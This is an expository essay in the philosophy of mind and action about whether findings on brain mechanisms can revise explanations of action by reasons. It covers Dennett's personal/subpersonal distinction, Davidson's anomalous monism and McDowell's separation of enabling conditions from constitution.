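# Reasons and mechanisms: can facts about the brain or a computation change how we explain intentional action?

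## Two ways of explaining what a person does

People explain what other people do by their reasons. For example, she left early because she wanted to miss the traffic. Psychologists and neuroscientists explain behaviour by what happens in parts of the person, mostly parts of the brain. Philosophers of mind and action have argued since the mid-twentieth century about how the two kinds of explanation are related. Some think that findings about the brain can correct an explanation by reasons, fill its gaps, or even change what we count as acting for a reason. Others think that explanation by reasons does not depend on brain science, which answers different questions however good it is. The dispute now extends to language models, whose behaviour users explain by beliefs and intentions and whose internal states researchers can inspect and alter.

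A woman gets on a bus because she thinks it goes to Westminster. Jennifer Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, uses a case like this to point out that the passenger would have got on a different bus if she had thought differently. So the explanation identifies something her boarding depended on. It also shows that boarding was sensible, given that she wanted to be in Westminster. A *reasons explanation* is one that shows that an action makes sense given the agent's beliefs and aims. Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, quotes John McDowell for a more demanding version, on which such explanations make a thing intelligible by showing that it is, or comes close to being, as it rationally ought to be.

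A neuroscientist could describe the same morning in terms of the woman's brain and body. Light from the sign on the front of the bus reaches her retinas. Her visual cortex processes the shapes of the letters, and this activity affects circuits that store what she has learned about bus routes. Signals from motor areas run down her spinal cord, her leg muscles contract, and her foot lands on the step. With enough detail, this account would explain why her leg rose when it did without needing to mention that boarding was a good idea.

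The neuroscientist's account describes a *mechanism*, a set of parts organised so that their activities together produce, or make up, what the whole does. Biologists understand some mechanisms of behaviour well, though nobody has an equally good account of boarding a bus. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, gives a well-understood example, the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. To explain this, researchers work out which parts of the worm are active and how those activities relate to one another, to the touch and to the retreat.

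Part of the dispute is whether the two accounts explain the same event. Hornsby would object to saying that they do, because a phrase like "the movement of a leg" mentions no person. On this view, someone who asks what caused that movement is no longer asking why the woman boarded.

### Dennett's distinction, and the case for subpersonal psychology

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the two kinds of explanation their usual names in his book *Content and Consciousness* (1969). He contrasted "the explanatory level of people and their sensations and activities" with "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". A *personal-level explanation* concerns what a whole person does or undergoes, while a *subpersonal explanation* appeals to the states and activities of the person's parts. The personal level includes more than reasons, and Dennett's own example was pain.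 He thought that once we have said that someone is in pain, knows where it hurts, and reacted because of it, we have said all we can at the personal level. Any further explanation must be about the nervous system, and is therefore no longer about persons and their pains. Dennett took the idea that explanation can stop this early from Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein.

Psychologists, meanwhile, had begun to use a kind of explanation that seemed to fall between the two levels. Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, traces it to work by J. A. Deutsch and Fred Attneave around 1960. In a *functional analysis*, the psychologist splits a capacity into simpler capacities and assigns each to a subsystem. Our passenger's capacity to spot the right bus might divide into picking out a moving vehicle from the background, reading the sign, and comparing the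 sign's text with a stored list of routes. Reading the sign divides again into finding edges, grouping them into letters, and matching the letters to known words. The psychologist continues until the tasks are simple enough for ordinary biology or mechanics to explain how they are performed.

A functional analysis may leave out what the subsystems are made of. Deutsch held that the precise properties of the parts do not matter, only their general relations to each other. That is why many philosophers have seen psychology as independent of neuroscience. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini reports joint work with Carl Craver that rejects this view. They argue that a functional analysis is an incomplete description of a mechanism, and that neuroscience supplies the missing parts. But their argument concerns the relation between two sciences of the subpersonal. If it succeeds,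 psychology needs neuroscience, but whether an explanation like "she thought it went to Westminster" needs either science is still open.

Functional analysis drew two objections, which are easy to confuse. The first is about the meaning of words. It holds that reading, comparing and deciding are things people do, so saying that a bit of cortex reads or decides attributes to a part what belongs only to the whole. Drayson compares this to water, which is wet although its atoms are not. Critics call this mistake the *mereological fallacy*, from the Greek for "part". They cite Wittgenstein's remark that we can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees or is conscious. In 2003, the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accused all of cognitive neuroscience of this fallacy.

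Dennett replied in 2007 that parts of brains turn out, surprisingly, to do things very like guessing, deciding and jumping to conclusions, and that the likeness is close enough to justify stretching the words. This reply is stronger in some cases than in others. It is much more plausible to say that a subsystem "judges" depth when it weighs conflicting evidence and settles on an answer than to say that a cell "prefers" vertical lines because it fires most for them. Hacker's complaint was about what it makes sense to say, which no experiment can settle alone. But Wittgenstein's own wording allows such words for whatever behaves like a human being, so Dennett can argue that some parts of brains qualify.

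The other objection is that functional analysis explains nothing. If we explain the woman's ability to read the sign by putting a little reader inside her head, we must then explain the little reader's ability, and so on without end. This is the *homunculus fallacy*, and B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist, distrusted inner psychological states largely for this reason. This objection has a stronger answer. Attneave had seen that the regress starts only if the inner agent has the same capacity we are trying to explain. A team of agents, each less able than the person, avoids the regress as long as each further division yields still less able agents, down to parts that need no psychological description. In 1978 Dennett illustrated this with an example from artificial intelligence. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English divides the task into recognising that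 something is a question, telling subjects from predicates and discarding irrelevant parsings, and keeps dividing until each remaining task is plainly mechanical. The answer works for a given capacity only if someone can actually continue the division down to such tasks.

In 1969 Dennett rejected talk of subsystems that believe or infer. He allowed only that neural states and events can have content, that is, carry information about something. By 1978 he had changed his mind and embraced the teams of homunculi. Dänzer (2023) makes this point in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, correcting Drayson, who presents the 1969 distinction as a defence of inner agents from the start.

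Between the two books he had also worked out a general account of when it is useful to explain a thing by beliefs and desires. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its moves. From the *physical stance* she would trace the machine's electrical state by the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the *design stance* she would use her knowledge of the program and assume that it runs as written. From the *intentional stance* she asks what goals the machine has and what information it has about the position, works out the most rational move, and expects the machine to make it. The prediction fails where the program falls short of the best play, but no other method was manageable with the strongest chess computers of the day. We predict the woman at the bus stop in the same way. On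 Dennett's definition, an intentional system is anything whose behaviour we can explain and predict like this, whether or not it "really" has beliefs. Taking the stance is a practical decision, which a player can reverse when the machine breaks down and needs repair. Dennett later took the stance towards subsystems of the brain and even towards thermostats, and Hornsby thought this amounted to giving up the distinction he had drawn in 1969.

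What did the defence of subpersonal psychology achieve? It made room for explanations that are about parts of people and are still psychological. It did not say how those explanations bear on reasons explanations, and as Drayson insists, nobody can read that off the distinction. One philosopher may use it and hold that beliefs are computational states of a subsystem. Another may use it and hold that nothing about subsystems helps us understand why the woman boarded. (Hornsby and McDowell read the second position into the distinction itself, a reading that others dispute.)

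### Correlates, enabling conditions and constituents

Suppose a researcher reports that a region of the woman's brain was active as she boarded. We would still not know how that activity relates to her action, and the possible answers have very different consequences.

The activity may be a mere *correlate*. London buses are red, and some cells in her visual cortex respond to red, so those cells will be active every time she boards. But if she chooses her bus by the sign alone, she would still board if the company painted its buses green or if an experimenter silenced the cells.

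The activity may instead be a cause of the boarding or an *enabling condition* for it, something that makes the action possible without being part of what it is. For example, circuits in her brainstem keep her awake. If they fail, she will not board the bus, but being awake is not part of what boarding a bus is. McDowell and Hornsby hold that all neural facts are enabling conditions for our actions and thoughts.

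The activity may instead be a *constituent* of the action. Placing her foot on the step, for example, is uncontroversially part of her boarding, rather than something outside it that brings it about. The controversial question is whether anything in her nervous system is also part of her boarding.

Experimenters can identify mere correlates fairly easily by suppressing the activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Telling enabling conditions from constituents is harder, because damage to either the brainstem or the motor cortex would keep the woman on the pavement. Craver proposed in 2007 that an activity is a constituent if it belongs to a part of the system, if changing it changes what the whole does, and if changing what the whole does changes it. Activity in the woman's motor cortex plausibly meets all three conditions, but activity in the circuits that keep her awake does not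 meet the third, because it changes little when she steps aboard.

The proposal faces a technical difficulty because constitution differs from causation. A cause is distinct from its effect, so an experimenter can in principle alter the cause while holding the effect's other causes fixed. But a whole is not distinct from its parts, since any change in the whole is already a change in some of them. An experimenter who makes the worm back up therefore changes its behaviour and some of its neurons together, and does not use the behaviour to act on the neurons. Kistler concludes that the experiments directly yield only causal information, and that scientists infer constitution by combining many such results with what they know of where and when the parts act. If that is right, no single manipulation can establish that some neural activity is part of an action.

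The word "constitutive" is also used in two senses in this debate. Philosophers who study mechanisms call a thing or activity *constitutively relevant* to a phenomenon when it is part of the mechanism responsible for it (Craver, Glennan and Povich, *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, 2021). When McDowell and Hornsby ask what constitutes a fact about a person, they are asking what that fact consists in, such as what it is for someone to think that a bus goes to Westminster. A circuit could be part of the mechanism by which the woman recalls the route without being any part of what it is to have that thought. An argument that moves from the mechanists' sense to McDowell's therefore needs an extra step to connect them.

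### Four claims that share the name autonomy

Philosophers who say that explanation by reasons stands on its own often call it *autonomous*. The word covers at least four claims.

| Claim | Applied to the woman on the bus | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducibility | No description of her neurons translates "she thinks it goes to Westminster", and nobody could derive the one from the other | A translation, or a strict law linking that belief to a type of brain state |
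| Self-sufficiency | "She thought it went to Westminster" can be a complete answer to why she boarded | A gap in the answer that only a fact about mechanisms can fill |
| Constitutive independence | No neural fact is part of what her boarding, or her thinking, is | A neural fact that belongs to the action or thought itself and does more than make it possible |
| Immunity to revision | No discovery about her brain gives a reason to change what we count as believing, or as boarding for a reason | A discovery that gives good grounds for splitting or redrawing one of those categories |

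Some of these claims support each other, and McDowell and Hornsby defend several of them together, but a person can consistently accept some and reject others. Donald Davidson, on Drayson's summary, held that reasons explanation is autonomous and also that each particular mental state is identical with some state that science describes. This position combines irreducibility with a rejection of constitutive independence. In the bus example, the woman's thought that morning would be an event in her brain, but no rule would let a neuroscientist work out from that event which thought it was.

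Irreducibility can be true even if self-sufficiency is false. Suppose it was raining, and the woman wanted to get dry as well as to get to Westminster. Boarding made sense for both aims. If only one of them moved her, we can't tell which from the beliefs and desires we have listed, and someone might hold that a fact about her brain would settle it. They can still deny that any description of her brain *means* that she wanted to get dry. They can also deny that the brain fact is part of the boarding, because explanations often cite things that are not part of what they explain, as when a burst pipe explains why a road is closed.

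A regular passenger might board the number 11 bus every morning without thinking about it. Suppose researchers found that such boardings depend on circuits that don't respond to her current beliefs about the route, so that she would board even if she knew the bus was diverted. We would then have some reason to classify these boardings as habit and stop saying that she boards because she thinks the bus goes to Westminster. A finding about the brain would have changed an explanation that cites her reasons. But on a day when she stopped, read the sign and chose the bus, her belief about where it goes could explain her action as completely as before.

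Immunity might survive even if irreducibility fails. Dänzer describes functionalists for whom "Paul believes that snow is white" means the same as saying that Paul has an internal state with that content which plays the role of a belief. For them, the first statement translates into a subpersonal one. Because the translation rests on what the words mean, they could add that no laboratory finding will overturn it. Brain research could show that Paul lacks such a state, but that would not change the concept of belief.

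Writers on both sides shift between these claims. Drayson at one point uses "autonomy" to mean simply irreducibility. Colombo (2012) is more careful in *Constitutive relevance and the personal/subpersonal distinction*. Arguing against Hornsby and McDowell, he separates whether subpersonal facts can be constitutively relevant to what persons do from whether knowing them can inform our explanations of it. Such distinctions matter because a proof that beliefs obey no strict laws would not show that reasons explanations have no gaps, and a case where brain research filled a gap would not show that neurons are part of what an action is. We therefore need to ask which of the four claims each argument for or against autonomy bears on. Davidson's argument about psychophysical laws is an argument for irreducibility.

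## Davidson: why no strict law links reasons to brain states

The American philosopher Donald Davidson presented this argument as the way out of an apparent contradiction. Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), accepted three principles that many philosophers thought could not all be true:

- Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones (the *interaction principle*).
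- Where one event causes another, a strict law covers the two (the *cause-law principle*).
- There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events (the *anomalism principle*).

These short names come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, which also explains that a strict law includes every condition that could prevent the effect. "Struck matches light" is not strict, because wet matches don't light. If nature is partly random, a strict law may give only a probability, but adding further conditions could not improve it.

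When the woman at the bus stop sees the sign, light from it causes her to believe that the bus goes to Westminster. The cause-law principle implies that a strict law covers this causal relation, but the anomalism principle implies that the law can't link a kind of light to a kind of belief.

Davidson's solution depends on the difference between an event and a description of it. An event, for him, is a particular dated occurrence, such as the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79. We can also describe that eruption as the worst news to reach Rome that year, but it destroyed Pompeii however we describe it. Laws, however, concern kinds of event, so whether we can bring the eruption under a law depends on how we describe it. There are laws about gas under pressure but none about bad news. The cause-law principle requires only that a cause and its effect have *some* descriptions that fit a strict law,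 even if those are not the descriptions we started with.

Suppose the woman's decision to board caused her leg to rise. Then some strict law covers the two events. The law can't be stated in terms of decisions, because by the anomalism principle no strict law uses mental terms. Davidson thinks that only physics could supply a complete system of strict laws, so the law must be physical, and the decision must have a physical description. He defines a physical event as one that has a physical description, so the decision is a physical event, and so is every mental event that causes or results from a physical one. Davidson called this position *anomalous monism*. It is monism because there is only one kind of event, and anomalous because mental events, described as mental, fall under no strict law.

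Earlier philosophers who identified the mind with the brain expected to need laboratory evidence, such as a finding that pain always accompanies a certain brain state. Davidson needs no such correlation to derive the conclusion that the woman's decision is some physical event, but his derivation doesn't establish which one.

The derivation depends on the cause-law principle, which Davidson at first assumed without argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later defences of it would work equally well for laws with exceptions. McDowell and Hornsby doubt the principle. Their doubts threaten the conclusion that mental events are physical, but not the anomalism principle, which is supported by a separate argument, and irreducibility depends on that argument.

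### Holism and the standard of rationality

Davidson approaches the anomalism principle through behaviourists' failure to define mental terms by behaviour. Suppose we say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers "Yes" when asked. This works only if he understands English, hears the sounds as a question and means to answer it. Each of these conditions uses another mental term. Davidson thinks the list of conditions never ends, because a belief or desire affects behaviour only in combination with further beliefs and desires.

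Suppose the woman at the bus stop raises her hand as the bus approaches. We take her to be hailing it, and so to want to get on. But suppose she also believes that every bus halts at this stop, whether or not anyone signals. She would then see no point in hailing it, so her raised hand is no longer good evidence that she wants to board. Perhaps she is waving to the driver, who lives on her street. Or perhaps she is hailing the bus after all, because she doubts that this driver follows the rules. Her arm could move in the same way in each case, and what we can infer from the movement depends on what else she thinks and wants. We can't establish those other attitudes first and then use them to infer this one, because our evidence for them is more behaviour that we have to interpret in the same way.

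Davidson calls this the *holism* of the mental. It applies to what a belief is as well as to how we find out about it. Someone who had no idea what a bus was, or that Westminster was a place, could not believe that the bus goes to Westminster.

Holism by itself does not rule out strict laws, since physical theory is holistic too. Davidson's example is length. Suppose we seem to find that one rod is longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first. We might suspect our measurements, or decide that the rods had changed size, rather than simply accept the result. If "longer than" were not transitive, nobody could assign lengths to anything. Davidson says that rules like transitivity are partly *constitutive* of the idea of a rigid physical object. He uses the word in roughly McDowell's sense, for what it is to have a length rather than for the parts of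 a mechanism.

For beliefs and desires, norms of rationality have this role. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) gives the example of someone who we are sure believes that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If she seems to say that Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we have probably misunderstood her. We can conclude this because we identify beliefs largely by their logical relations to one another, not because surveys have found such contradictions to be rare. States that often violated the simplest of those relations would not be beliefs. People can still be confused or inconsistent, but we can make out their mistakes only against a background of attitudes that mostly make sense.

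An interpreter has to find the person she is interpreting largely reasonable. Physicists also follow norms, such as preferring simpler theories, but those norms don't require them to find the objects they study reasonable.

An example shows how this excludes strict laws. Suppose researchers have found a pattern of neural firing in everyone they have tested who wanted to board a bus, and they propose a strict law that anyone with the pattern wants to board. They then find the pattern in the woman with the raised hand, but she lets the bus go, walks home, and tells a friend that she was only waving to the driver. Everything else they learn about her fits this story. If they keep the law, they must credit her with a desire that makes the rest of her conduct senseless. They would be using the firing pattern as their test for the desire, and Davidson would say that they had changed the subject.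 If they go by her conduct as a whole, the law has an exception. They could refine the description of the pattern, but further evidence about another person could raise the same difficulty. In Davidson's view, no tight connection can hold between descriptions of the mind and descriptions of the brain, because we must judge the first by a person's whole background of reasons and the second by physical theory.

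Many critics object to this step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they typically reply that physical concepts share whatever feature is supposed to set the mental apart, or that the feature doesn't exclude laws. In Davidson's own example, length and temperature each have constitutive rules, yet a metal rod lengthens in a lawful way as it gets hotter, so a difference in constitutive rules is not enough to rule out laws. Davidson also needs the premise that considerations of rationality could always give us reason to depart from a physical test for a desire, however carefully we had refined it. He made this plausible but did not demonstrate it, and he wrote in 1970 that nothing he could say about irreducibility deserved to be called a proof. When the philosopher J. J. C. Smart suggested that the argument might seem circular to its opponents, and that in the end one must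 weigh relative plausibility, Davidson agreed.

Davidson held a form of *interpretationism*, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be correctly interpretable as having them, given the whole pattern of one's behaviour. He wrote that "what we could not interpret is not thought". Anyone who rejects this view has a way to resist his argument. They could hold that a belief is an inner state which interpreters merely detect. Rational behaviour would then be evidence of belief, as a fever is evidence of infection, and a better test could overrule it. The researchers could reasonably trust their firing pattern over the woman's own story.

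### The artificial man and the computer program

In *The Material Mind*, Davidson asks what we would learn about psychology if we knew everything about the physics of the brain. He imagines that scientists build an artificial man, called Art, from a few dollars' worth of water and other common materials. Art is physically just like a human being, inside and out, and nobody who watched him, prodded him or talked to him would guess where he came from. His makers can explain every movement he makes. They know, for example, exactly how a pin entering his skin produces a jump and the sound "Ouch!"

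Davidson thinks the scientists studying Art know no more about what he means or believes than the rest of us could find out by talking to him. Suppose they discover exactly which sights and sounds lead Art to say "That's a whale". To know what he means, they must also know what he would say if he learned the thing was not a mammal, which depends on what he means by "mammal". They must also know what he would say about a whale that looked tiny if he believed he was looking through the wrong end of a telescope. They can take Art apart and work out his answers without asking him anything, but they would still have to interpret those answers as they would a person's.

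The evidence can also support more than one interpretation of what someone says. If a man says "That's a shooting star", he may mean that it is a star and believe that some stars are small and cold. Or he may mean that it is a meteorite and believe what most of us believe about stars. More evidence may decide this case, but Davidson thinks there will always be others in which all the evidence fits two combinations of meaning and belief. Examining the mechanism would not decide between them.

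Davidson distinguishes his argument from two popular ones. Some philosophers argued that no physical description could cover every greeting, because people greet one another by bowing, winking, whistling and so on. Davidson answers that things can also acquire a positive charge in endless ways, yet acquiring a charge is a physical event. Others pointed out that the same gesture may signal assent in Austria and dissent in Greece. But Austria and Greece are physically different places, so a broad enough physical description would distinguish the two cases.

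Davidson claims that nobody could determine from Art's circuits alone whether Art is angry, or where Art thinks Beethoven died. But he accepts that what is inside Art matters. If we opened Art up and found a radio receiver through which somebody else controlled him, we would no longer be tempted to say that Art had thoughts. Davidson adds that "any important difference under the skin might make us hesitate". He also expects knowledge of the brain to make an enormous difference, in the long run, to the study of perception, memory and dreaming.

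Art's makers copied a human body, whereas a programmer designs her machine's inner workings and chooses what its symbols are to stand for. Davidson considers the programmer's case in "Representation and Interpretation" (1990, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*). A program specifies its symbols by their form alone. Someone who knows the program can explain why the machine prints one string of marks after receiving another, but she has not yet explained what the marks are about, or whether they are about anything for the machine.

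Davidson compares the problem to counting animals when you have forgotten the words "sheep" and "goat". You can pick out each animal by its number, and you can list the sheep as animals 1, 2, 4 and so on. But the list won't help you say that goats in general have horns, or classify the next animal. Similarly, a physical vocabulary may be able to pick out each individual thought but have no general term for a given kind of thought.

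Davidson also sets a high standard for crediting a machine with thoughts. He considers it only a metaphor to say that a chess computer plays chess, whereas Dennett would explain its moves by its goals and its information about the position. For Davidson, a player who wants to win at chess needs a general idea of winning, which involves the ideas of a rule and a game, and must have other desires that can compete with the desire to win. A computer that prints the departure time of a flight from Turin does not know when the flight leaves unless it knows what a flight is and where Turin is. A machine with thoughts must also have a history of causal contact with the world, because nothing can have thoughts about stars or squid without some causal link to them. Davidson thinks an artefact could in principle meet all these conditions, but even then, knowing its program and its physics would not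 be the same as knowing what it thought.

The point about symbols is weaker than it looks, because a researcher who studied the program together with the machine's surroundings and history would know a good deal about what its symbols stand for. Davidson needs the constraint of rationality to explain why even this researcher must interpret the machine as she would a person, and he calls the argument from norms the most important one.

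### Hedged laws and the causal work of the mental

Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking is computation over inner representations, objected that most other sciences lack strict laws too. Geologists say that a winding river wears away its outer banks, but they know that this fails if the river freezes or if engineers line the bank with concrete. The law is *hedged*, which means that it holds other things being equal. Geology, biology and economics rely on such laws throughout, so on his view the lack of strict laws does not make reasons special.

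Davidson could accept much of this. In 1970 he wrote that most science probably consists of generalisations that could become exact only in a different vocabulary. By 1993, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he accepted hedged laws linking the mental and the physical, for example that people who believe they are pregnant tend to stop smoking. But once he allows such laws, his argument sets no obvious limit to how useful brain research could be in explaining action. Neuroscientists might link desires to neural activity as reliably as geologists link rivers to erosion. Davidson can still point to a difference in how we treat the exceptions. When a person is an exception, we try to explain it by asking what it would have been reasonable for them to do, which we don't do when a river fails to erode its bank.

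Jaegwon Kim argued that Davidson's own commitments threatened to bring strict laws back. Davidson holds that the mental *supervenes* on the physical, which means that two events alike in every physical respect can't differ mentally. *A dilemma for anomalous monism* (McLaughlin 2015) examines a problem that readers have drawn from Kim's work. If physical duplicates must match mentally only within any one possible world, nothing follows about what would happen if things were different, so Davidson has not said how the mental *depends* on the physical. If they must match across all possible worlds, then anything physically just like the woman at the bus stop would have to want what she wants, which looks like a law without exceptions. McLaughlin argues that this dilemma is false, but that a related one remains a serious and unresolved problem for anomalous monism.

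*The Material Mind* gives a defender of Davidson part of a reply. It says that two events that differ mentally must differ physically, but that no single physical difference need separate every such pair. The generalisation that troubles Kim would have to describe the woman's complete physical state, and probably her surroundings and past as well, so only an exact duplicate would satisfy it. We could not support it by observing other people or use it to predict what they want. For Davidson, a law is a generalisation that its instances support, so this would not count as one. But to protect irreducibility this way, the defender has to concede that the physical facts completely fix the mental facts.

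Kim, Ted Honderich and others also objected that anomalous monism makes the mental causally irrelevant. A red brick breaks a window because of its weight and speed, not its colour. If strict laws mention only physical properties, then perhaps the woman's desire moves her leg only because of its physical properties. That it is a desire to get to Westminster would matter no more than the brick's colour. Philosophers call the view that the mental has no effects *epiphenomenalism*.

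Davidson answered in "Thinking Causes", which Heil and Mele (1993) published in *Mental causation* with replies by Kim, Brian McLaughlin and Ernest Sosa. He held that causation relates events, however we describe them. If the woman's desire is a certain neural event and that event caused her leg to rise, then her desire caused her leg to rise. On this view it makes no sense to ask which of an event's properties did the causing. *Anomalous Monism and the Causal Efficacy of the Mental*, a dissertation, traces much of the quarrel to a disagreement about what properties are. It reads Davidson as treating them as no more than predicates we apply to things, while many of his critics treat them as real features of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* identifies a gap in Honderich's reasoning. Even if an event must have physical properties to cause anything,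 it does not follow that those properties alone are responsible for what it causes.

But we can put the worry without asking which property did the causing, by asking whether the woman would have boarded the bus if she had not wanted to get to Westminster. Davidson argued that supervenience gives mental properties a role here, because if her desire had been different, something physical about her would have been different too, and physical differences affect what happens next. *Can counterfactuals save mental causation?* argues that this inference is invalid, although its author also thinks that supervenience and epiphenomenalism are incompatible. For claims about what would have happened, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" do not in general imply "if A, then C". Supervenience guarantees that some physical fact would have been different, but not that the difference would have kept her off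 the bus.

Davidson can also answer by appealing to hedged laws. People who want to get somewhere and think that a bus goes there tend to board it, and this generalisation mentions what they want. Sosa replied that if hedged laws are enough to show that desires matter, it is unclear why causation should need strict laws as well. Without that requirement, Davidson can no longer derive the claim that mental events are physical. If we grant his premises, he has an argument that the woman's desire caused her to board, but his account of why it matters that the cause was a *desire* is less secure. Explanations that cite reasons need both.

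### What kind of autonomy this supports

*Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026), a conference abstract, still groups Davidson with McDowell and Hornsby as holding that the personal and subpersonal levels are independent. Davidson's argument from rationality, if it succeeds, shows that they are independent in the sense that the personal level can't be reduced to the subpersonal. The argument is strong if interpretationism is true, but much weaker otherwise.

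Davidson does not accept constitutive independence in any general form. On his view, a person's decision *is* a physical event. He also writes that some physical state, "largely centered in the brain", constitutes a person's ability to speak a language. This sense of "constitutes" is close to the mechanists'. But he would deny that we could learn from a description of that state what it is to understand English, which is what McDowell would want to know.

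Davidson thinks explanations by reasons are only partly self-sufficient. We can explain an action by its reasons without knowing any law or mechanism that connects them. But he thinks the "because" in such an explanation is partly causal, since a person may have a good reason for what she does and yet act for another, a problem he had raised in 1963. David Hume, for example, admitted in an appendix to his *Treatise* that he could not reconcile two of his theses. He made the admission because he believed he could not reconcile them and wanted to reveal it. If the admission was a physical event, Davidson argues, its causal history must include events or states identical with that belief and that desire. An explanation by reasons therefore commits us to a claim about the action's physical causes, even though we usually can't say what they were. If we knew that no such events or states had played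 a part, we would have to give up the explanation.

The argument also leaves our mental concepts open to revision, including by brain science. Davidson says that accepting strict laws about desire would be changing the subject, but he immediately adds that there is no clear line between changing the subject and saying something new about the old one. If neuroscientists proposed to redraw the category of desire, we would have to look at the details to decide which they were doing.

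## McDowell and Hornsby: mechanisms enable action but do not constitute it

Davidson argued that beliefs and desires must meet standards of rationality and therefore fall under no strict law, but he still held that a person's reasons are physical events. John McDowell agrees that rationality has this role but thinks Davidson had no need to identify reasons with physical events. His "Functionalism and Anomalous Monism" (1985) discusses *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing that a bus goes to Westminster or wanting to be there. In the central passage, quoted in McKay's *Causality in a McDowellian World* (2014), McDowell says that these attitudes have "their proper home" in explanations that show things to be as they rationally ought to be. He contrasts these with explanations that present something as an instance of how things generally tend to happen.

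Suppose a transport planner knows that nearly everyone who waits at a certain stop at 8.40 gets on the number 11. He can cite this pattern to explain why a particular woman got on, and his explanation would be just as good if boarding were pointless for her. An explanation by her reasons would hold even if nobody else had ever taken that bus, as long as boarding made sense given what she thought and wanted. McDowell's standard also admits actions that are only close to rational, because people make mistakes. If she misread a 17 as an 11, we can still see why she got on.

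McDowell describes the contrast using the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's phrase "the space of reasons". Sellars thought that when we say someone knows something, we are placing her state in the space of reasons, where people justify what they say, rather than describing it as a scientist might. McDowell extends the phrase to belief, intention and everything else we understand by such standards, and he contrasts this space with the "realm of law". But he does not think the space of reasons is supernatural. Children learn to respond to reasons as they grow up and learn to speak, and he calls the result "second nature". He also accepts that they could not learn this without the capacities of a normal human body.

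Macdonald, in *The Two Natures*, objects that a contrast between norms and laws leaves out much of biology. Biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals to reproduce. A heart that doesn't pump is failing to perform its function, however common such failures become, so this scientific explanation involves a standard. Macdonald thinks explanations of this kind could extend to beliefs and desires, and that we might have to revise our understanding of those states as a result. As Macdonald reads him, McDowell holds that only the standards of *rationality* set reasons apart, so biological functions belong with physics rather than with reasons. McDowell can point out that the woman can ask whether her reason for boarding is a good one and change her mind, which a heart can't do. But his case then rests on what is special about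 reasoning, because the claim that science deals only in laws can't support it.

The 1985 contrast is about kinds of explanation, so it mainly supports irreducibility. In a later essay about perception, McDowell said more about how mechanisms relate to what whole creatures do.

### The frog and the frog's eye

McDowell's "The Content of Perceptual Experience" (1994), reprinted in Noe and Thompson's *Vision and Mind* (2002), criticizes a theory of consciousness that Dennett published in 1978. On this theory, subsystems in the brain process information about a person's surroundings, and some of the results reach a short-term memory store that feeds the system controlling speech. The person is conscious of whatever that system could report, so her conscious experience is her access to some of the content that her subsystems process.

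McDowell tests this idea on a simpler animal. In 1959 J. Y. Lettvin and colleagues published a paper called "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain". Dennett approved of a suggestion to speak instead of what the frog's eye tells the *frog*. McDowell thinks this change hides a problem. To say that the eye "tells" the brain something is a metaphor for a signal that passes from one part of the frog to another, such as the circuits that control its movements. An account of such signals doesn't mention the frog as a recipient. Dennett's theory fills this gap for human beings by giving us access to our own inner content, but McDowell finds it ludicrous to suppose that a frog learns about bugs by consulting its own interior. A frog perceives its surroundings. We can say metaphorically that the environment tells the frog things, and it is also literally true that the frog finds out that something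 is there.

McDowell says that two kinds of evidence bear on what exactly the frog finds out. One is how frogs live, and what they would need to notice to live that way. A casual observer who sees frogs catching bugs will suppose that they can see that a bug is present. The other is how their eyes work. Researchers found that a frog's visual system responds to any small moving speck, so McDowell thinks we should say, at most, that the frog learns that something bug-like is in a certain place. That is good enough for the frog, because the speck is usually a bug.

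The frog's finding something out is a fact about the whole animal, but a discovery about its eyes gives us a reason to change our account of that fact. McDowell calls this interplay "perfectly intelligible" and says only that it is no reason to mix the two stories. This is an important concession, because it allows discoveries about an animal's parts to change our account of the whole animal, at least where perception is concerned. He says that moving from frogs to adult human beings "makes all kinds of differences", but he gives no reason why the interplay should stop at frogs.

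McDowell resists a different claim, that a frog's perceiving consists in the processing in its visual system. He borrows Dennett's description of the brain as a *syntactic engine*. Such a device responds to the form of its internal signals, not their meaning. A pocket calculator, for example, produces the right digits without knowing what a number is. McDowell thinks the same is true of the visual system, which doesn't know that there are bugs, or even light. Scientists describe it *as if* it interpreted clues about the outside world, and he thinks they could hardly do without this description. But in his view only the animal is a *semantic engine*, a thing for which signs have meaning, and it is one because it lives competently in an environment.

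McDowell therefore separates two questions. The *enabling* question is what makes it possible for the frog to see a speck, and the answer describes its eyes and nerves. He insists that this question needs an answer, because the frog's competence would be a mystery if we opened it up and found only uniform jelly. The *constitutive* question is what it is for a frog to see a speck. For McDowell, it is for the frog to be in touch with a feature of its surroundings, as part of the life that frogs lead. Similarly, the processing in the woman's visual cortex enables her to read the sign on the bus, but her reading the sign is not that processing.

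McDowell argues that it would be disastrous to let a single account answer both questions. If the frog's visual system only behaves as if it had information about bugs, and the frog's having information consists in what goes on in that system, then the frog's information starts to look like a mere manner of speaking too. This argument is effective against Dennett's 1978 theory, because a person's dealings with meaning can't consist in her access to meaning inside her if there is none.

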